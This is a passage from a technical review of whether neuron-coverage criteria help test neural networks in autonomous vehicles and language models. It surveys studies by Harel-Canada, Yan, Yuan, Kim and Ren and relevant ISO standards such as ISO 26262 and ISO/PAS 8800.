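In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) argue that developers can't enforce what an individual neuron means, whereas a programmer writes a condition in a program to describe a class of situations. Developers can only study a neuron's meaning afterwards by reverse engineering, for instance with maps of the pixels that influence the neuron most. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that coverage of a network's internal structure will bring direct benefits, though they regard the criteria of Sun and colleagues as complementary to their own work.

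The objection seems right, at least about demonstrating the absence of unintended functionality. Suppose the tests never cover the pair formed by neuron 40 in one layer and neuron 7 in the next. No requirement mentions either neuron, so the team can't trace the pair to one. The team can generate an image that covers the pair and check whether the network labels the image correctly. That may expose an error, but it doesn't show whether the pair serves a purpose that someone asked for, because the team judges the image by its content, as it would any other test image.

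Covering the pair does not rule out unintended functionality either. A pedestrian detector might respond to zebra crossings instead of people and still pass most of its tests, because people are often on crossings. Its neurons would change sign like those of any other detector, so coverage could reach 100%. Salay and Czarnecki count passing or failing a test for the wrong reason as unintended functionality, and propose a separate requirement, MLTE1, to analyse the reasons behind test results. Coverage does not provide this analysis, which depends on methods for interpreting the network.

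Better interpretation of neurons would weaken the objection. If engineers could establish that a neuron responds to zebra crossings, an uncovered pair that included it would at least suggest which images to add. They would still have inferred the neuron's meaning from the trained network instead of taking it from a requirement, and would have to infer it again after retraining. In the 2018 edition, coverage appears to have a more modest role, as one way of revealing unintended behaviour. That role is easier to fill, because tests chosen for coverage would only need to expose wrong outputs that other tests miss.

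Cheng and colleagues prefer to measure coverage of driving situations. Experts list conditions such as weather, landscape and partly hidden pedestrians, and the test data should cover their combinations. With 20 conditions of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. If the data only has to cover every pair of values from two different conditions, there are 1,710 pairs. A gap in coverage is easy to interpret, for example as "no images of hidden pedestrians in snow". Cheng and colleagues point out that the approach fits ISO 26262, which highly recommends deriving test cases from classes of equivalent inputs.

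### What the standards include now

Neural coverage appears in at least one international document on software testing. The ISO/IEC technical report TR 29119-11, *Software and systems engineering* (2020), has a chapter on white-box testing of neural networks, meaning testing that looks inside them. It lists six measures: neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage, and includes a clause on how effective they are. The report offers guidelines on AI-based systems in general and is not an automotive standard, so it does not require carmakers to use these measures.

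In ISO/IEC's newer specification, TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), unit testing typically concerns code structures such as modules "beneath the level of the AI model", and structure-based techniques apply to these code-level elements. Model testing is a separate level that deals with risks such as incorrect results and bias. Clause 7.4.4 is titled "Specialist test coverage measures", but the specification's table of contents does not list the individual measures, unlike that of the 2020 report.

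This division suits the way engineers build neural networks. ISO 26262's metrics still apply to the code around the weights, but evidence about the model has to come from elsewhere.

For cars, the main document on that evidence is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification on safety and artificial intelligence that tailors and extends ISO 26262 for AI systems. Clause 12 covers verification and validation, including methods for testing AI components. Annex C analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. Annex F covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks, which matters here because ISO 26262 measures structural coverage unit by unit and a network has no obvious units. Both annexes are informative, meaning they contain guidance but no requirements.

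The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 explains that AI applications vary too widely, and the field moves too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product. Developers must instead make a safety argument for their particular system. They can offer neural coverage as part of the evidence if they can explain what it contributes.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British standards body BSI, gives an example of such an argument. According to Hawkins, verification has to provide evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, and confidence in the absence of "unintended functionality and properties". The new specification therefore keeps one of the old purposes. Developers derive the tests with methods from the 2018 edition of ISO 26262: analysing requirements, equivalence classes and boundary values,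 and guessing where errors are likely. Hawkins does not list structural coverage among the requirements, though the worked example doesn't address everything in ISO/PAS 8800.

The example is a stop-sign detector. One safety requirement is to detect a sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Hawkins translates this and two other requirements, on false detections and position, into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of detection accuracy. The detector must reach that score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. People who did not develop the model assemble the verification images and add difficult combinations, such as fog with an obscured sign in low light. Another test increases artificial haze until the detector fails, and the chosen model keeps its score up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins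 reports no neuron or sign-sign coverage, and no test aimed specifically at unintended functionality.

Completeness comes instead from the data, which must include images of every viable combination of the six features. There are at most 1,728 combinations. This is the kind of coverage Cheng and colleagues had in mind, and their pairwise version would reduce the list of combinations to 183 items. When the team in the example checked its images against the list, it found too few with heavy rain and generated more.

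## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Early evidence that tests with higher coverage expose more wrong outputs came from tools such as DeepXplore and from the DeepGauge criteria, and it relied heavily on searches for errors. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued that those searches, rather than high coverage, had probably found the faults.

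Coverage criteria divide a network's possible behaviour into many small regions, such as the sections of a neuron's range in k-multisection coverage. In a preliminary study, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout this space, whereas natural inputs were very sparse. A tool that looks for adversarial examples can therefore find them almost anywhere, whether or not it aims for uncovered regions. DeepXplore's results fit this explanation, since the tool found more disagreements between networks with its coverage term switched off. A direct test of whether higher coverage finds more faults has to vary coverage and count the errors.

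### Raising coverage during an attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran such a test on a large scale. They started from two standard attacks: Carlini–Wagner, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the network's error, up to a fixed limit. To each attack they added a regularizer, an extra term that rewards higher neuron coverage. The Carlini–Wagner version looks for the change δ to an image x that minimises:

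α · L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σₗ div(outₗ(x + δ), U)

The first term pushes the network h away from the correct label y, and the second keeps the change small. The third compares the activations in each layer l with U, a uniform distribution in which every neuron in the layer is equally active. The divergence, div, is zero when the two match and grows as activity concentrates in a few neurons. Minimising it activates neurons that would otherwise stay inactive. The weight λ on the third term ranged from 0 to 100,000.

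They attacked four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and two versions of the DAVE-2 steering network. Every test suite began as 100 images spread equally over the classes. They varied the settings to produce 2,095 suites and measured neuron coverage at four thresholds. At a threshold of 0.2, the regularizer raised coverage by an average of 17% relative to the unaltered images. Keeping all suites the same size was a good choice, because adding tests can raise both coverage and the number of errors found.

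Harel-Canada and colleagues then correlated coverage with three properties of a test suite. The first, defect detection, is the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. For the steering networks, they divided the angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and counted a prediction in the wrong interval as an error. They measured the second, naturalness, with two scores from research on image generators. The Inception Score is higher when each image is easy to recognise and the set is varied, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is lower when the altered images resemble the originals. The third, output impartiality, is highest when the network's predictions are spread evenly over the classes.

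Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations each for defects and impartiality. Naturalness, which was measured with two scores but not on the digit networks, also had 64. The table gives the average correlations at a threshold of 0.2 and the number of correlations, across all thresholds, that were both favourable and strong (an absolute value of at least 0.7).

| Property | Better when | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | Strong and favourable |
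|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | higher | 0.09 | −0.08 | 2 of 64 |
| Naturalness: Inception Score | higher | −0.23 | −0.45 | 1 of 32 |
| Naturalness: FID | lower | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0 of 32 |
| Output impartiality | higher | 0.05 | 0.20 | 3 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural images and more biased predictions. The averages clearly support only the claim about naturalness. On one DAVE-2 network under PGD, the correlation between coverage and FID was 0.97, so the images with the highest coverage looked least like real roads. However, more than half of the naturalness results for PGD were not statistically significant.

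The correlation between coverage and defects found was negative in 33 cases, not negative in 23, and unavailable in eight. For the same digit network, it was 0.76 under the Carlini–Wagner attack and −0.16 under PGD. Coverage is therefore a poor predictor of how many errors a suite finds, but these results do not show that higher coverage reduces that number.

The average correlations with impartiality are slightly positive, the opposite of what bias would produce. The claim of bias relies more on a separate experiment with 300 digit images, 30 of each digit. After the attack raised coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of the images as an 8. Images of 8 activate more neurons than most other digits, so an attack can raise coverage by making other digits look like an 8.

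One limit of the design is that the regularizer conflicts with the attack's main objective. The average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as λ rose from 0 to 100,000, but adding any second objective to an attack usually makes it less successful. A fair control would add an equally demanding objective unrelated to coverage.

The other limit is that the regularizer raises coverage by making each image activate more neurons at once. A suite can also gain coverage from different images that each activate different neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two neurons, one that detects vehicles and one that detects stop signs. A single image containing both objects covers both neurons, but so do two ordinary photographs with one object each. The experiment tests only something like the single-image approach.

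The study by Harel-Canada and colleagues is therefore good evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal when altering images. It doesn't show whether a team that collects ordinary road photographs would find more errors with a high-coverage set than with a low-coverage set of the same size. That question is closer to ISO 26262, where developers derive tests from requirements and then measure their coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation but do not call neuron coverage useless.

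They also ran the original DeepXplore and DeepTest tools and found no strong positive correlation between coverage and defects. Many of the driving images had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels. No driver could steer correctly from such an image, so an "error" on it is not evidence of a fault in the network.

### Coverage and robustness

At the same conference in November 2020, Yan, Tao and colleagues examined whether coverage helps developers improve a network, in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. Programmers write tests for uncovered code and fix the bugs they find. The nearest equivalent for a network is to generate inputs it gets wrong and retrain it on them. Yan and colleagues retrained eight image classifiers over ten rounds, each time adding the 250 adversarial examples that raised coverage most.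 By the end, coverage had risen on every criterion, but none of the eleven measures of attack success and robustness had improved steadily. Most correlations between coverage and these measures were below 0.4.

Yan and colleagues also compared DeepHunter, a tool that uses coverage to guide changes such as blurring and rotation, with PGD, which ignores coverage. On the three networks that read house numbers, between 62% and 92% of DeepHunter's images caused errors, against almost 100% of PGD's. DeepHunter did better on one of the eight networks, VGG-16, with 94% against 89%. PGD's changes to individual pixels were also far smaller, but this comparison is unfair to DeepHunter because, as they acknowledge, rotating a picture changes many pixels a great deal and leaves its content intact.

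In a more informative experiment, Yan and colleagues modified the gradient attack to limit the change in coverage during its search. The attack still succeeded almost every time, so a network can fail on inputs that hardly add to coverage. This supports Li and colleagues' explanation.

Retraining helped mainly against the kind of image change used in the retraining. Coverage-guided examples made the house-number networks 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate on similar images, but their accuracy under PGD remained about 1% or less. Training on PGD examples raised accuracy under PGD to between 45% and 51%, but lowered accuracy on the coverage-guided images by about 5 points. Blur and rotation may well matter more to a carmaker than PGD, but a carmaker can create those changes without measuring coverage.

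### A criterion without thresholds

These results might only mean that the criteria were too crude. In 2023 Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no threshold for an engineer to choose and measures how activations vary together within a layer. For a layer with m neurons, it is:

NLCₗ = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The covariance, cov, is positive when the activations of two neurons tend to rise and fall together, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. NLC adds up the results for all layers, so a test suite scores highly if it spreads the activations widely. NLC outperformed the older criteria in experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

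*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova et al., 2026) objects that NLC isn't really a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, although the suite still contains the first two tests and may have improved.

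Yuan and colleagues' remedy was to ignore any test that lowers the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the later tests don't count and the score stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding the other two raises it to 62.5. Kim and colleagues ran the same ImageNet photographs through three networks in 20 random orders, and the lowest score was 7% to 10% below the highest. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so the rest of the network had little influence on the score.

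NLC has no upper limit either, so a team can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. This is a serious problem for a substitute under ISO 26262, where developers have to judge whether coverage is sufficient. An NLC score also doesn't show what is left to cover. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still guide automatic test generation.

They also dispute how Yuan and colleagues evaluated it. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a set of adversarial examples should score higher than a set of ordinary test images because it reveals more faults. But a suite of unusual cases may find many faults and cover little, just as one failing test of a program covers less code than a large suite that passes. Kim and colleagues recommend testing criteria against a wider range of faults, including developers' mistakes in building and training a network. They say that coverage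 studies have concentrated on adversarial examples and that no comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists yet.

### Whether code coverage passes the same test

Researchers disagree about how well code coverage itself predicts fault detection. Yan and colleagues treat the link between code coverage and software quality as well established. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite Inozemtseva and Holmes's 2014 paper, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. Both views may be partly right. A developer who writes more tests to reach uncovered code will probably find more bugs, but a test suite with higher coverage doesn't necessarily find more bugs than another suite of the same size.

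If code coverage is also a weak predictor of fault detection, the experiments on neural networks don't show that the analogy has failed. Under ISO 26262, an untested branch is worth examining because it may reveal a gap, even if test suites with higher branch coverage don't find more faults on average.

This is a good defence of code coverage, but it works less well for neurons, which no requirement mentions. Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that single neurons are the right units, and cite a visualisation of neurons that respond to a mixture of cats, foxes and cars. Because a gap in neural coverage is hard to interpret, neural coverage needs evidence of fault finding more than code coverage does.

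### Language models and better controls

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, provide some of the controls that earlier studies lacked, though on text rather than driving. They tested neuron coverage, three DeepGauge criteria, two versions of NLC and a criterion based on causal links between neurons. They left out sign-sign coverage because it takes a lot of computation. The networks were transformers, the type used in today's language models, with up to 7 billion parameters.

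The first experiment by Ren and colleagues addresses a weakness in the evidence for DeepGauge, where adding adversarial examples also doubled the number of tests. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 adversarial versions, which the model got wrong, or 5,000 noisy versions, which had similar small changes but the model still got right. For models of the Llama and GPT type, neuron boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the adversarial texts and 21.6 with the noisy ones. Over all criteria and model types, the adversarial texts added only about 0.3 points more than the noisy ones (Ren and colleagues give both 0.28 and 0.32). Nearly all the increase therefore came from adding altered texts, whether or not the model got them wrong.

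Coverage did better as a measure of variety. In one classification experiment, Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. For Google's BERT model, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 59% to 67.5% when they doubled the texts in one category, and reached 83% with two categories. The last two sets are the same size, so quantity can't explain the difference. This comparison, which was missing from Sun and colleagues' experiment with digits, suggests that coverage can depend on the range of a test set as well as its size.

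In the other experiment on variety, they compared a full set of real texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of it. Coverage followed the expected order, with the real texts highest, in 26 of 33 configurations. This result is less secure because Kim and colleagues have challenged the experiment's design, which Yuan and colleagues also used for NLC. Kim and colleagues made altered copies of 100 well-chosen images and found that the copies retained most of the full set's diversity, as measured by the network's activations. The difference in diversity between the real and altered texts may therefore be smaller than the experiment assumes.

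Finally, Ren and colleagues generated new texts with and without guidance from coverage, the comparison that DeepTest's results needed. They replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words, and counted how many of 10,000 altered texts made a classifier change its answer:

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
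| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

The combined gain is 4.56 percentage points, as the abstract states. The introduction's figure of 3.35% doesn't match these results. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more adversarial texts than random changes did, which could be due to chance. The two boundary criteria helped more, which makes sense because they measure activations outside the range seen in training.

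Even this gain may not come entirely from coverage. The guided search keeps any text that raises coverage and alters it again, so changes accumulate, whereas the random method appears to alter only the original texts. Using all three criteria gives a text more ways to qualify for keeping, and repeated changes may cause more errors regardless of coverage. Keeping the same number of texts at random and altering those again would show how much of the gain is due to coverage.
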